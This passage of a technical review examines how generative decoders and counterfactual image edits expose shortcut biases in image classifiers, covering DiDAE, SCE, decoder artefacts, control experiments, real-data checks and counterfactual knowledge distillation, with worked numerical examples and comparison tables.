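In October 2026, Bender and colleagues also used DiDAE to search for the directions that a given classifier relies on. They took 6,144 directions from a public sparse autoencoder, a model that learns many directions in CLIP's code and represents each picture with only a few of them. The search first fits a linear approximation of the classifier that uses as few directions as possible. For each direction the approximation uses, the search moves the codes of many images along it and checks whether the approximation's prediction changes. If it does, the search decodes the moved code into a picture and runs the real classifier on it. A changed prediction counts only if re-encoding the new picture confirms that the code's component along that direction moved as intended.

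They tested the search on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, after filtering its training images to make a jet of water a shortcut for fireboats. The water jet ranked first. It produced 444 flips in the linear approximation, of which 109 also flipped the real classifier and 92 passed the final check. A direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" had the second most flips in the approximation, 309, but only 4 passed, so without decoding, a user might have wasted time on it.

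The second test used a classifier that had learned to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no planted shortcut. The top direction changed the body of the car, which is a valid feature. Rail tracks came second, with 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti came third. The search found both without anyone having to name them first. Earlier research had reported the graffiti shortcut, but Bender and colleagues describe the tracks as a new finding.

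In many of the track edits, the decoder also rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails, and often no car remained. The classifier labelled these empty tracks as freight cars. This shows that it associates tracks with freight cars, but not that tracks would outweigh a clearly visible passenger car, because a classifier with only two answers has to choose one even when the picture contains no car. Among the real test photographs with tracks, it misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. The final check confirms that the intended component moved, but not that everything else stayed the same. The first author judged which directions were spurious, and Bender and colleagues call for a study with people who don't know which method made each picture.

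In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues report another unplanted bias, in a classifier trained to recognise blond hair in the original CelebA portraits. For the same face, SCE produced one picture with a different hair colour and another with altered male or female features. They conclude that the classifier also relies on gender. Their evidence is a few pictures, but gender and hair colour are known to be correlated in this dataset.

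The medical tests are less informative about unknown shortcuts, because the researchers knew the shortcut each time. Bender and colleagues had planted the link between hospital and diagnosis in the tissue slides. Zeng and colleagues named the pacemaker in advance as the feature to remove from chest X-rays. FiRe changed the classifier's prediction for every X-ray, with a mean pixel difference of 0.049, compared with 0.088 for DiME. In the published examples, the pacemaker disappears and the surrounding anatomy is largely unchanged. This shows that a diffusion decoder can cleanly remove a known object from a medical image, but not that a doctor would have discovered an unknown shortcut from the pictures.

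## Changes in the decoded image that are not bias

In many of DiDAE's edits of freight cars, the decoder rebuilt the whole scene when it only had to add rails. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier also relies on the new background. Such a change is an artefact if it comes from the encoder, the decoder or the perturbation and not from anything the classifier uses. A control that detects one of these causes can miss another.

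### Blur and lost detail

A decoder trained with squared pixel error blurs details that the latent code doesn't determine. Suppose a wrinkle is equally likely to cross a pixel or to run beside it, so the pixel is either 0 or 1. A decoder that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, while one that outputs 0 or 1 is wrong half the time and has a mean squared error of 0.5. Training therefore moves the output towards 0.5, and the wrinkle becomes a grey smear. A viewer who compares the smear with the original photograph may suspect that the classifier relies on skin texture, but the smear would appear even without a perturbation.

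GANs with encoders lose detail too. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) edited celebrity portraits with such a model in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. With a better generator and extra encoder training, they reduced the mean squared difference between originals and reconstructions from 0.177 for a standard version to 0.103. Because the reconstructions were still imperfect, they compared the classifier's output on an edited portrait with its output on the unedited reconstruction rather than the original.

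Comparing the decoded image with the reconstruction cancels only the blur that both share. The decoder learned to rebuild images from the encoder's codes, so it may produce a blurrier image from a perturbed code. Farid and colleagues list occasional blur and distorted faces and bodies among the failures of LDCE, their latent diffusion method. These failures got worse when a photograph contained several objects. They attribute most of the failures to the diffusion model, so a distorted bystander in an edited photograph is not evidence about the classifier.

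Diffusion decoders can also add fine detail. On ImageNet, the summed pixel difference between original and edited images was 12,375 for one version of LDCE and 5,038 for a method that edits pixels directly under a strict limit. Farid and colleagues attribute the high value to small details that the decoder fills in, which were not optimised to change the classifier's prediction.

### Mixed codes and unfamiliar codes

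When a latent code is entangled, perturbing it to change one property also changes another. This is why swapping codes altered the digits in *Signal is Harder*, and why perturbing the top dimension for the COVID-19 images changed both the patient's position and the lungs.

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) met the same problem in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*. They trained a network that takes a StyleGAN2 code and a list of desired attributes and outputs a new code. The training loss rewards the desired attributes and closeness to the original code, but it does not penalise changes to unspecified attributes. In their examples, other attributes changed along with the intended one. They interpret this as a sign of realism, since attributes can depend on each other, but they also name poor disentanglement as a drawback of the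 method. Realism conflicts with disentanglement because a realistic picture of an older man may need greyer hair, and a viewer then can't tell whether the hair or the rest of the face changed the classifier's answer.

The mixing also affects the numerical scores that Alipour and colleagues report. The sufficiency score of an attribute is the probability that changing it turns a negative answer into a positive one. If adding makeup also makes a face look more feminine, the score for makeup includes the effect of gender. They assume for simplicity that the attributes are independent, which hides this problem.

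A decoder can also produce artefacts when it receives a code unlike any it was trained on. The code's length, meaning its distance from the origin, is a poor test for this. If a code has 100 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, its length is usually close to 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Moving the code by 5 units at right angles to itself gives a length of √125, or 11.2, which is still less than two standard deviations above average. But the component along the direction of movement has risen from 0 to 5, and a standard normal draw exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million times. Comparing this component with its values for real images is a better test, and the October version of DiDAE does this.

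Even if the decoder was trained on every part of a code, the combination may be new. This may explain the deformed nines in latent adversarial debiasing, where every codebook vector had appeared in training.

### Correlations that the generator has learned

In some portrait datasets, people who wear hats often wear glasses too. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) shows that when a GAN is trained on such portraits, moving a latent code in the direction that adds glasses also adds a hat. A viewer might blame the hat for a change in the classifier's answer, even though the hat comes from the correlation in the GAN's training data.

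Their correction changes the glasses while keeping the estimated hat score constant. Let w_g and w_t be the directions for glasses and hats, each of length 1, and let c be their inner product w_g · w_t. With b_g as the offset of the glasses score, the new code is

z′ = z − 2 (w_g · z + b_g) / (1 − c²) × (w_g − c w_t).

Suppose c is 0.6 and the glasses score is 2. Moving the code by −4 along w_g reverses the glasses score but also changes the hat score by −2.4. The corrected step, −6.25 (w_g − 0.6 w_t), changes the glasses score by −4 without changing the hat score, but it moves the code 5 units instead of 4. The correction also requires knowing about the hats, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that attributes outside the formula can still change.

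In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN2 to vary the hair length of artificial faces, and a similar correction helped only partly. Without it, shorter hair made faces look more masculine. The correction largely removed this effect, but longer hair still sometimes came with a beard on men's faces. They suggest that men with long hair often have beards in the generator's training pictures, or that their method introduced the link. The correction treats hair and beards as straight directions in the latent space, so it can miss a more complicated relationship between them.

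The added beards may have concealed a bias. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that gender classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair, but that hair length made almost no difference for men. They suspect that the beards helped the classifiers recognise long-haired men as male, which offset the effect of the hair. An unwanted change can therefore cause a false negative as well as a false positive.

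### Visible changes that did not cause the flip

Sometimes the classifier's answer flips for a reason other than the clear change in the decoded picture. Farid and colleagues found signs of this in DVCE, a diffusion method from 2022. DVCE guides the editing with both the classifier to be explained and a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. At each step, it rotates the second classifier's gradient to within a set angle of the first classifier's gradient.

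While generating 100 pictures, Farid and colleagues found that about 98 per cent of the gradient pairs were more than 60 degrees apart. With a limit of 30 degrees, a rotated direction has a component of 0.87 (cos 30°) along the first classifier's gradient and a component of 0.5 at right angles to it, which comes from the helper. Yet the pictures looked much like those produced with the helper alone. The first classifier's larger component may have added mostly noise that was too faint to see but could still change that classifier's prediction, while the helper's component produced the shapes that people noticed. If so, a viewer would attribute the helper's associations with a class to the first classifier.

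A decoder can cause the same confusion without a helper if it leaves faint patterns in the image that the classifier responds to. This may be why a second network confirmed so few of DiME's flips on the portraits with a copyright tag.

### Counting the extra changes

A network trained to recognise facial attributes can estimate how many of them an edit changes. An edit meant only to add or remove a smile should have a count of 1. For portraits of 256 by 256 pixels, Farid and colleagues list averages of 7.41 for DiVE, 2.63 for DiME, 2.44 for LDCE, and 1.56 and 1.87 for two versions of ACE. Newer decoders tend to change less than DiVE's VAE, but on average they still change more than the smile.

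These counts are not error rates. Farid and colleagues point out that an extra change may be correct. If a smile classifier also relies on gender, a picture can explain it faithfully only if gender changes too. The counts also omit anything the attribute network doesn't recognise, such as an odd background. Only a user study could show how often such pictures mislead viewers.

### Shortcuts that the decoder cannot draw

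In Darlow and colleagues' one-pixel problem, a single bright pixel in the top row reveals the class of each digit. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so one pixel accounts for about 0.13 per cent of an evenly weighted pixel loss. If the pixel should be 1 and the decoder draws 0, the mean squared error rises by 1/784, the same increase as an error of 1/28, or 3.6 per cent of the brightness range, at every pixel. The decoder can therefore lose the entire shortcut and raise the loss no more than a slight blur would. Larger marks can be lost in the same way, since a 10-by-10 mark covers only 0.15 per cent of a 256-by-256 photograph.

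A VAE can reach a lower loss by leaving the pixel out of its latent code, because of the KL term. A decoder that isn't given the class minimizes its squared error by setting each of the ten possible pixels to 0.1. The summed squared error on them is then 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. With a standard Gaussian reconstruction term, which halves the squared error, storing the class would reduce the reconstruction loss by 0.45. But storing one of ten equally likely classes adds at least ln 10, or 2.30, to the KL term. Multiplying the reconstruction term by 100, as in Signal is Harder, would make the pixel worth storing.

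If the code already stores the digit's strokes, the decoder can infer the class from them and the pixel from the class, so the code needs to store almost nothing extra. But the decoder may then be unable to draw the pixel separately from the digit. Changing the code would turn a 7 into a 2 while the pixel in the top row moves, and few viewers would look at it.

When encoding and decoding remove a shortcut, such as a single pixel, the effect depends on the classifier's input. If the classifier takes decoded images, its answer may change before any perturbation because the shortcut is missing. A search for the smallest change can then use only the remaining features, so the viewer sees a less important one. If the classifier takes latent codes and the encoder has dropped the pixel, the classifier cannot learn the shortcut, and the decoded images give no sign of what is missing.

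A related limitation of GANs is that they may never produce some combinations of properties. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that they had no tools to determine which faces a given generator can produce.

### Traces of cameras and compression

Some shortcuts are invisible even in the original photographs. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn photographs into features for other tasks. Photographs of different subjects often come from different cameras or go through different processing, which leaves slight patterns in the pixels. For example, in a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

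To test whether networks use such traces, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings and recompressed the training photographs, varying the proportion that followed this rule. The stronger the link between class and compression, the better the trained networks' features revealed the JPEG settings, and the more a change of settings interfered with recognising the subject. With a strong link, the networks learned to use compression as a shortcut, so their accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same link.

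The experiments concern encoders, so applying their results to decoded perturbations is an inference. A blurry decoder probably erases traces of compression and similar processing. Blurring the training images noticeably reduced the networks' sensitivity to such processing, and a VAE's blur may have the same effect on a test image. A classifier that relied on compression traces might then change its answer on the unperturbed reconstruction, even though a viewer would see only blur.

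A sharper decoder may reproduce the traces that compression and resizing leave in photographs. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images of the ImageNet classes generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and compressed all the images with the same high-quality settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on the original photographs. By contrast, when they assigned JPEG settings to real photographs at random, the trained network's features predicted the settings hardly better than chance. They conclude that generators may imitate the traces that accompany each subject in their training data.

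If that is right, an edit that turns a lifeboat into a fireboat might add both a jet of water and the faint trace typical of fireboat photographs. The classifier might respond to the trace, and the viewer would wrongly attribute its response to the water. Saving every decoded picture with the same settings would not solve this, because the artificial pictures in the experiment already had uniform compression.

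The danger is probably modest for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. In the standard ImageNet collection, the association between class and JPEG settings was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers describe the resulting sensitivity as mild. The danger could be much greater in medical datasets whose positive and negative images come from different hospitals, because the hospital and the label can be almost perfectly correlated.

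### Measuring how much follows the perturbation

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph's class a probability of 0.92 on the original, 0.70 on the reconstruction and 0.40 on the perturbed picture. The probability falls by 0.52 in total, but encoding and decoding account for 0.22 of that, and only 0.30 follows the perturbation. Someone who skipped the reconstruction would attribute the whole fall to the change in the latent code.

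How much of the fall is due to the reconstruction and how much to the perturbation depends on the scale. In terms of the score ln(p / (1 − p)), the three values are 2.44, 0.85 and −0.41, so the reconstruction has a larger effect (a fall of 1.59) than the perturbation (1.25). When p is near 1, a small change in probability can be a large change in the score, which is a reason to report both.

In this example, the classifier's answer stays the same after reconstruction, since 0.70 is still well above one half. If the reconstruction had scored 0.45 in a two-class problem, the answer would have flipped before the code changed, and the perturbation could not explain the flip. One can run this check on a whole test set before perturbing any codes. If many answers change, the decoder is removing or adding something that matters to the classifier, perhaps a shortcut that the decoder can't reproduce.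 The check requires a classifier that takes images as input, because one that reads only the latent code gives the same answer however badly the decoder works.

Random latent changes of the same length as the perturbation show how much of its effect a change in an arbitrary direction would produce. One draws many random directions, scales each to that length and decodes the results. If the random changes in the example lowered the probability from 0.70 to 0.66 on average, movement in an arbitrary direction would account for 0.04 of the 0.30 drop, leaving 0.26 that depends on the chosen direction. If the latent dimensions have very different spreads, the lengths should be measured in standard deviations.

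This test is easy to pass, however. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has a mean absolute cosine of only about 0.08 with the direction a linear classifier responds to. A perturbation computed from the classifier's gradient will therefore nearly always change the classifier's output more than a random one of the same size, even if its effect is purely adversarial. The random pictures are more useful for checking the viewer. One can mix them with the perturbed pictures, without saying which is which, and ask people what changed. If people report softer edges equally often in both, the softness probably comes from the decoder.

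Dash and colleagues tested a classifier that labels portraits as attractive or not. For comparison, they used two ordinary image changes, a horizontal flip and an increase in brightness. Their bias score is the share of all portraits whose label changes to "attractive" minus the share whose label changes to "not attractive".

| Change to the portrait | Labels changed | Changed labels that became "attractive" | Bias score |
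|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |

Brightness changed more labels than any of the edits did, so the number of changed labels alone would not distinguish a preference for pale skin from general instability. The direction of the changes does distinguish them, because brightness changed labels about equally often both ways, while the edits with pale skin nearly always made the classifier's output more favourable. But an artefact can also change labels in one direction. If the generator smoothed every face while making it paler, the smoothing could produce the same score. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found the dataset's labels for pale skin inconsistent, so it is less certain what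 an edit learned from those labels changes in the image.

Repeating the edit with different random seeds exposes changes that depend on chance. Farid and colleagues recommend this for LDCE because the noise added at the start influences which features appear in the result. If an irrelevant change has a one-in-five chance of appearing with each seed, and the seeds are independent, it will appear with all five seeds only about once in 3,125 trials. Retraining the decoder from different starting weights similarly tests for quirks of one particular decoder.

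Retraining a decoder with a new random seed doesn't remove a correlation in the training data. GANs trained on the same portraits may all learn to draw hats with glasses, so agreement among them is weak evidence. A decoder trained on other pictures, in which hats and glasses occur separately, is a better test. A different kind of decoder can also help, since a VAE and a diffusion model are likely to fail in different ways. But if two decoders disagree, one may be unable to draw the shortcut.

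### Asking people what else changed

Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate every face they generated, because the generator could change more than they intended. They produced 1,000 grids of eight faces, combining two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. Five people rated each face for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake the picture looked. Including those for the 5,000 random faces used to find the latent directions, the 520,000 ratings cost about 6,240 dollars, at 1.2 cents each, and took roughly ten hours.

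The researchers also had people rate the random faces instead of using an existing attribute classifier, because the classifier's biases would have entered the latent directions. In the grids, the human ratings replaced the intended values. For example, one published face was generated with settings for a woman, but the annotators saw a man, so the researchers counted it as male. They discarded faces that looked fake or fell between the intended categories, which left 5,713 of the 8,000.

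They then estimated the effect of each attribute on a gender classifier's errors. The linear form of their model is

e = β₀ + Σ_j β_j x_j + noise,

where e is the error on a face, x_j indicates whether the face has attribute j, and β_j is that attribute's effect with the others held constant. They used the logistic version, which suits errors between 0 and 1. If longer hair sometimes brings a beard with it, the beard has its own term, and the model no longer has to attribute its effect to the hair.

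In a test on real photographs of members of parliament, error rates were highest for dark-skinned women. Using the ratings of the artificial faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that skin tone had a negligible effect, while gender, age, hair length, makeup and facial hair mattered. They attribute the difference to hair length, which correlates with skin colour and gender in the photographs. Their result applies to the two classifiers they trained, not to the commercial systems in the earlier study.

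The ratings cover only the attributes on the list. After collecting them, the researchers noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Nobody had rated earrings, so the model could not separate their effect from that of gender. This is a serious limitation in a search for an unknown bias, because the important attribute may not be on the list. Asking raters what else changed would help, but they would still miss changes that people cannot see. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that even subtle artefacts can affect a classifier.

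Human checking of this kind has also worked for face recognition. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), annotators provided more than 500,000 annotations of artificial faces and confirmed that the edits had changed the intended attributes. They also judged whether two pictures showed the same person, which matters because an edit that changes the apparent identity would make a correct system look wrong.

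### Steering edits away from a known confounder

In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) try to prevent one unwanted change. They edit chest X-rays with a diffusion model to change a classifier's prediction of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The confounder is a visible mark that accompanies the disease without being part of it. In one dataset it is a black dot that the researchers added, and in the other it is a real medical support device. In nine images out of ten, the mark is present if the person has the disease and absent if the person is healthy.

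A separately trained detector recognises the mark. At each denoising step, the method reduces

λ_c L_class + λ_d L_det + λ_p L_perc.

The first term moves the picture towards the other diagnosis, the second discourages changes to the mark, and the third keeps the picture close to the original. The λ values set the terms' relative weights. Without the detector, the edits mostly added or removed the dot, but with it they kept the dot and changed the lungs. The share of edits that left the detector's output unchanged rose from 25.75 to 97.75 per cent for dots and from 76.25 to 99 per cent for devices.

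The version without the detector is more informative for someone looking for an unknown shortcut. The classifier recognised 97 per cent of the effusions with a dot but only 2.2 per cent of those without one, so an edit that removed the dot revealed what the classifier relied on. The detector suppresses this evidence, but it could be useful in a second search, after someone has found the dot and wants to know what else the classifier uses.

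The method works only for known confounders, because it needs a detector trained to find them. Fathi and colleagues add that when a dataset contains several confounders that are hard to detect, the detector may block only some of them. The detector can also make mistakes; the one for devices was right for 79.2 per cent of the healthy patients who had a device.

Their results for the dots also suggest that the visible change does not fully explain the flips. With the detector, every edit changed the classifier's answer, although nearly all the dots stayed as they were. The same classifier answered "healthy" for only 8 per cent of real X-rays of healthy people that contained a dot, so edits that merely made the lungs look healthy should seldom have changed its answer while the dot remained. The dots may have changed too little for the detector to register, or the classifier may have responded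 to the minor changes throughout the picture that Fathi and colleagues name as a limitation.

The edited lungs contained useful information about the disease. Adding 200 of the pictures to the training data raised accuracy on healthy people with a dot from 8 to 53.1 per cent, compared with 16.6 per cent when the added pictures were made without the detector. A doctor might therefore see a plausible change in the lungs in one of these X-rays and wrongly assume that it had changed the original classifier's answer.

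## Checking a suspected bias against real data

Someone who compares decoded pictures of birds may suspect that the classifier uses the background. Controls on these pictures can strengthen or weaken the suspicion, but the pictures were all generated by a decoder. Real photographs make it possible to test the suspicion without relying on a decoder.

The test needs class-labeled photographs that the classifier was not trained on. Someone labels each background as land or water, preferably without seeing the classifier's answers, which might influence how they label unclear cases. Counting how often each background occurs with each class shows whether the background predicts the label. Comparing accuracy on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images gives evidence of whether the classifier uses the background. The numbers in this table are invented.

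| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (aligned) | 475 | 466 | 98.1% |
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Landbird on land (aligned) | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 958 | 95.8% |

The classifier is right about 98.5 per cent of the aligned photographs but only 44 per cent of the conflicting ones, a gap that can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 95.8 per cent. It probably uses both the bird and the background, because it would get every conflicting photograph wrong if it used only the background, and should do about equally well on both kinds if it ignored the background. The average group accuracy, which is the mean of the four group accuracies, is 71.3 per cent. This is also the overall accuracy to expect if all four groups were equally common.

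Fifty conflicting photographs are enough here, because the standard error of the 44 per cent is about 7 points. Often there are far fewer conflicting images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a tumour classifier on 800 tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection, in which the hospital matched the diagnosis 98 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 99.0 per cent on 200 held-out images with the same bias, but 55.3 per cent on a test set with 1,700 images in each group, and only 9.2 per cent in the worst group. The 200 held-out images included only two from each conflicting group, so they could hardly have revealed the problem.

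### Changing the attribute in the photograph

A gap between groups can have causes other than the suspected bias. For example, waterbirds on land may be further from the camera or half hidden by grass. One can rule out these causes by changing the background and keeping the bird the same.

Suppose someone cuts 100 waterbirds out of their photographs and pastes each one onto a lake background and a forest background. The classifier recognises 96 of them on the lake and 55 in the forest. It recognises 43 birds only on the lake and two only in the forest. Since the birds are the same, their pose and distance cannot explain the difference. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, so comparing the two pasted versions is fairer than comparing a pasted version with the original.

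Because the images in Square are artificial, Delzer and Bender could vary the attribute freely. They generated images over a grid of brightness values for the square and the background, and plotted the classifier's output. The boundary between the classes was almost horizontal, so the output depended on the background's brightness and hardly at all on the square's. The same kind of test would work for the copyright tag on portraits, since one can change a tag's opacity without altering the face.

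Other attributes are harder to change on their own. Shifting the colours of a tissue slide towards another hospital's staining leaves any differences in sharpness or preparation unchanged. Changing a person's apparent gender in a portrait requires a generative model, which brings back the decoder and its artefacts. For such attributes, comparing groups may give the best evidence available.

### Shortcut or part of the class?

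Neither test determines whether the classifier ought to use the attribute. The Follicles dataset, for example, has 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles, the structures in which egg cells develop. The classifier has to tell primordial follicles from growing ones. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that the stage depends on the layers of granulosa cells around the egg cell and is not defined by size, although growing follicles are usually larger. The dataset contains 776 small and 155 large primordial follicles, and 117 small and 459 large growing ones, so a rule based only on size would be right 82 per cent of the time.

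Cell layers and size both predict the label, and only someone who knows the biology can say which of them defines the class. Size is less obviously irrelevant than a copyright tag, because follicles naturally get larger as they mature. The classifier's purpose also matters. The images come from tests of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' offspring, in which researchers compare the numbers of follicles at each stage. If a chemical made follicles swell without maturing, a classifier that relied on size would count too many as growing.

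If someone wrongly accepts size as part of the class, the classifier will keep using it as a shortcut and making errors on follicles of unusual size. Mistaking a real feature of the class for a shortcut can damage a sound classifier. For example, if someone retrained a classifier to ignore the brown patches on bad lemons, it might become more equally accurate on lemons with and without patches but worse at finding bad fruit.

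### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, makes this human decision part of the training. The person does not have to name the bias or label any attribute. They see an image next to its edited version and judge whether the edit has changed the true class. Bender and colleagues call this judge the teacher and the classifier the student. One round works as follows:

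1. For each image, SCE produces an edited version that changes the student's answer.
2. The teacher compares the two pictures.
3. If the true class has not changed, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The student trains again on the enlarged set.

Suppose a hair-colour classifier relies on gender. Editing a picture of a blond woman makes the face male, and the student's prediction changes to "not blond". The teacher still labels the hair as blond, so the method adds the picture to the training set as a blond man, a combination that was rare before. If the edit had darkened the hair instead, the teacher would have accepted the new class and the method would have discarded the picture.

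Feedback accuracy determines when training stops. It is the share of edits on validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the teacher accepts 60 of 200 edits before retraining and 150 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.75. Ordinary validation accuracy would be a poor stopping criterion because the validation images are biased too.

Feedback accuracy is reliable only if the teacher and the decoder are. A teacher who believes that size defines the stage would accept edits that only enlarge a follicle, so the score would be high even though the student still relied on size. The score could also rise if the decoder could not draw the bias attribute, because the teacher would then see only changes to the signal attribute.

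To test how much the teacher's answers matter, Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on Square, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two brightness values. One was a person, and another, the oracle, was a network trained on data without the planted correlation. The third checked whether an edit had changed mainly the pixels that a mask marked as relevant. These three all improved the student, and the oracle helped most. The fourth accepted or rejected edits at random, and its wrong answers reduced the student's accuracy to chance. The gain therefore comes from the teacher's answers, not from the extra pictures.

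### Results with 1,000 images

For their main comparison, Bender and colleagues used Follicles and biased samples of 1,000 images from four other datasets. In these samples the attribute matched the class in 98 per cent of the images, a correlation of 0.96. CFKD raised the average group accuracy from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent on Square and from 51.3 to 79.6 per cent on portraits with a copyright tag. Adding diffusion-made variants that were not targeted at the student's weaknesses gave only 54.9 and 63.1 per cent. CFKD also worked when the correlation was perfect, with no conflicting images in the training set.

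The method's results depend heavily on how it edits images. When ACE replaced SCE, the result on the portraits was almost the same, at 79.4 per cent, but there was no improvement on Square or on tissue images. This fits ACE's tendency to miss a bias that fills the picture. DiME lowered the accuracy on tissue from 55.3 to 48.4 per cent. If the edits contain adversarial patterns instead of the bias attribute, a teacher will correctly label the class as unchanged, but adding the edited images to the training data may not reduce the bias.

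Delzer and Bender extended the comparison to nine settings in April 2026. For each dataset except Follicles, they made a symmetric version, with few conflicting images in both classes, and an asymmetric one, with few in only one class. The smallest groups had eight training images each. The methods they compared with CFKD all need labels for the bias attribute:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.
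- Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the attribute, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to this direction.

The table gives average group accuracy in per cent, with correct attribute labels for these four methods.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
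|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling and tag, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling and tag, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond and gender, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond and gender, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
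| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings. On asymmetric Camelyon17 it brought no gain, and its accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. On Follicles it led DFR by only 1.2 points. The Follicles test set has about 150 images, and the smallest group should contain about a dozen, so one image could shift the average by two points.

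The 2026 paper is not an independent confirmation, because both its authors also worked on the 2025 paper and the CFKD scores are identical to the decimal in the five settings the papers share. The DFR results differ. On Follicles, DFR scored 73.3 per cent in 2025 and 82.7 per cent in 2026, which removes most of CFKD's advantage there.

The setup also put two of the other methods at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images that the classifier has not trained on, but here it had to reuse training images, usually 32 of them, most of which the classifier already labelled correctly. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to repair one that was already biased.

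Bender and colleagues write that CFKD was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect attribute labels. But CFKD's teacher in this comparison was an oracle network, which in the 2026 study was trained on a balanced version of the data. Anyone with such data could train a good classifier directly. The table therefore shows what CFKD can achieve when nearly all the teacher's answers are right. A human teacher might do as well, but would have to judge about 4,000 edits, since Delzer and Bender generated four for each image. At five seconds per edit, this would take more than five hours.

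### When the attribute labels are missing or few

Someone who doesn't know the bias has no attribute labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for every image and groups images with similar heatmaps, and a person then decides which groups reflect a shortcut. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on a plot. In four of the nine settings, they found no usable labels. On the symmetric portraits with a tag, SpRAy labeled 30 non-smiling faces as having a bold tag, but only six had one.

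SpRAy sometimes found patterns other than the planted bias. In one case, it separated out tissue images with a black bar across them, all from the same class. In another, it grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. These patterns may have been real biases, but there were no labels to test them with.

Poor labels sometimes made a correction harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy was 79.8 per cent with correct labels and 68.8 per cent with SpRAy's labels, which is lower than the uncorrected classifier's 72.5 per cent.

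Even correct labels did not solve the problem of choosing settings. When a group has only two validation images, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. If a corrected classifier is right about 40 per cent of the images in a conflicting group, it still has a 16 per cent chance of getting both validation images right. If someone tries 20 equally poor settings with independent results, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will get both right. Delzer and Bender saw this kind of failure on the asymmetric hair-colour data. P-ClArC's validation score was highest when it changed an early layer of the network, but its test score was highest when it changed a middle layer.

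### Keywords from captions

Some methods search for an unknown bias in the classifier's mistakes on real images and need no decoder. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced an early one, Bias-to-Text (B2T), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. It collects the images of one class that the classifier got wrong, has a captioning model describe them, and extracts frequent keywords. It then scores each keyword a with CLIP, which measures how well a word fits a picture:

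score(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images),

where sim is the average similarity. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "bird" scored about zero because it fits both sets equally well. The keywords usually name the bias-conflicting attribute. For a classifier that associates blond hair with women, B2T returned "man", because blond men were the ones it got wrong.

B2T also found biases that nobody had planted. One classifier tended to label ants as bees when the caption mentioned a flower. Another failed on wardrobes in photographs from low-income countries. The keyword for these photographs was "cave", apparently because the rooms were dark.

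Such a keyword still needs checking. Dark photographs may simply be harder to classify, with no shortcut involved. When "bee" appeared as a keyword for the class "fly", the cause was that pictures of bees had been mislabeled as flies.

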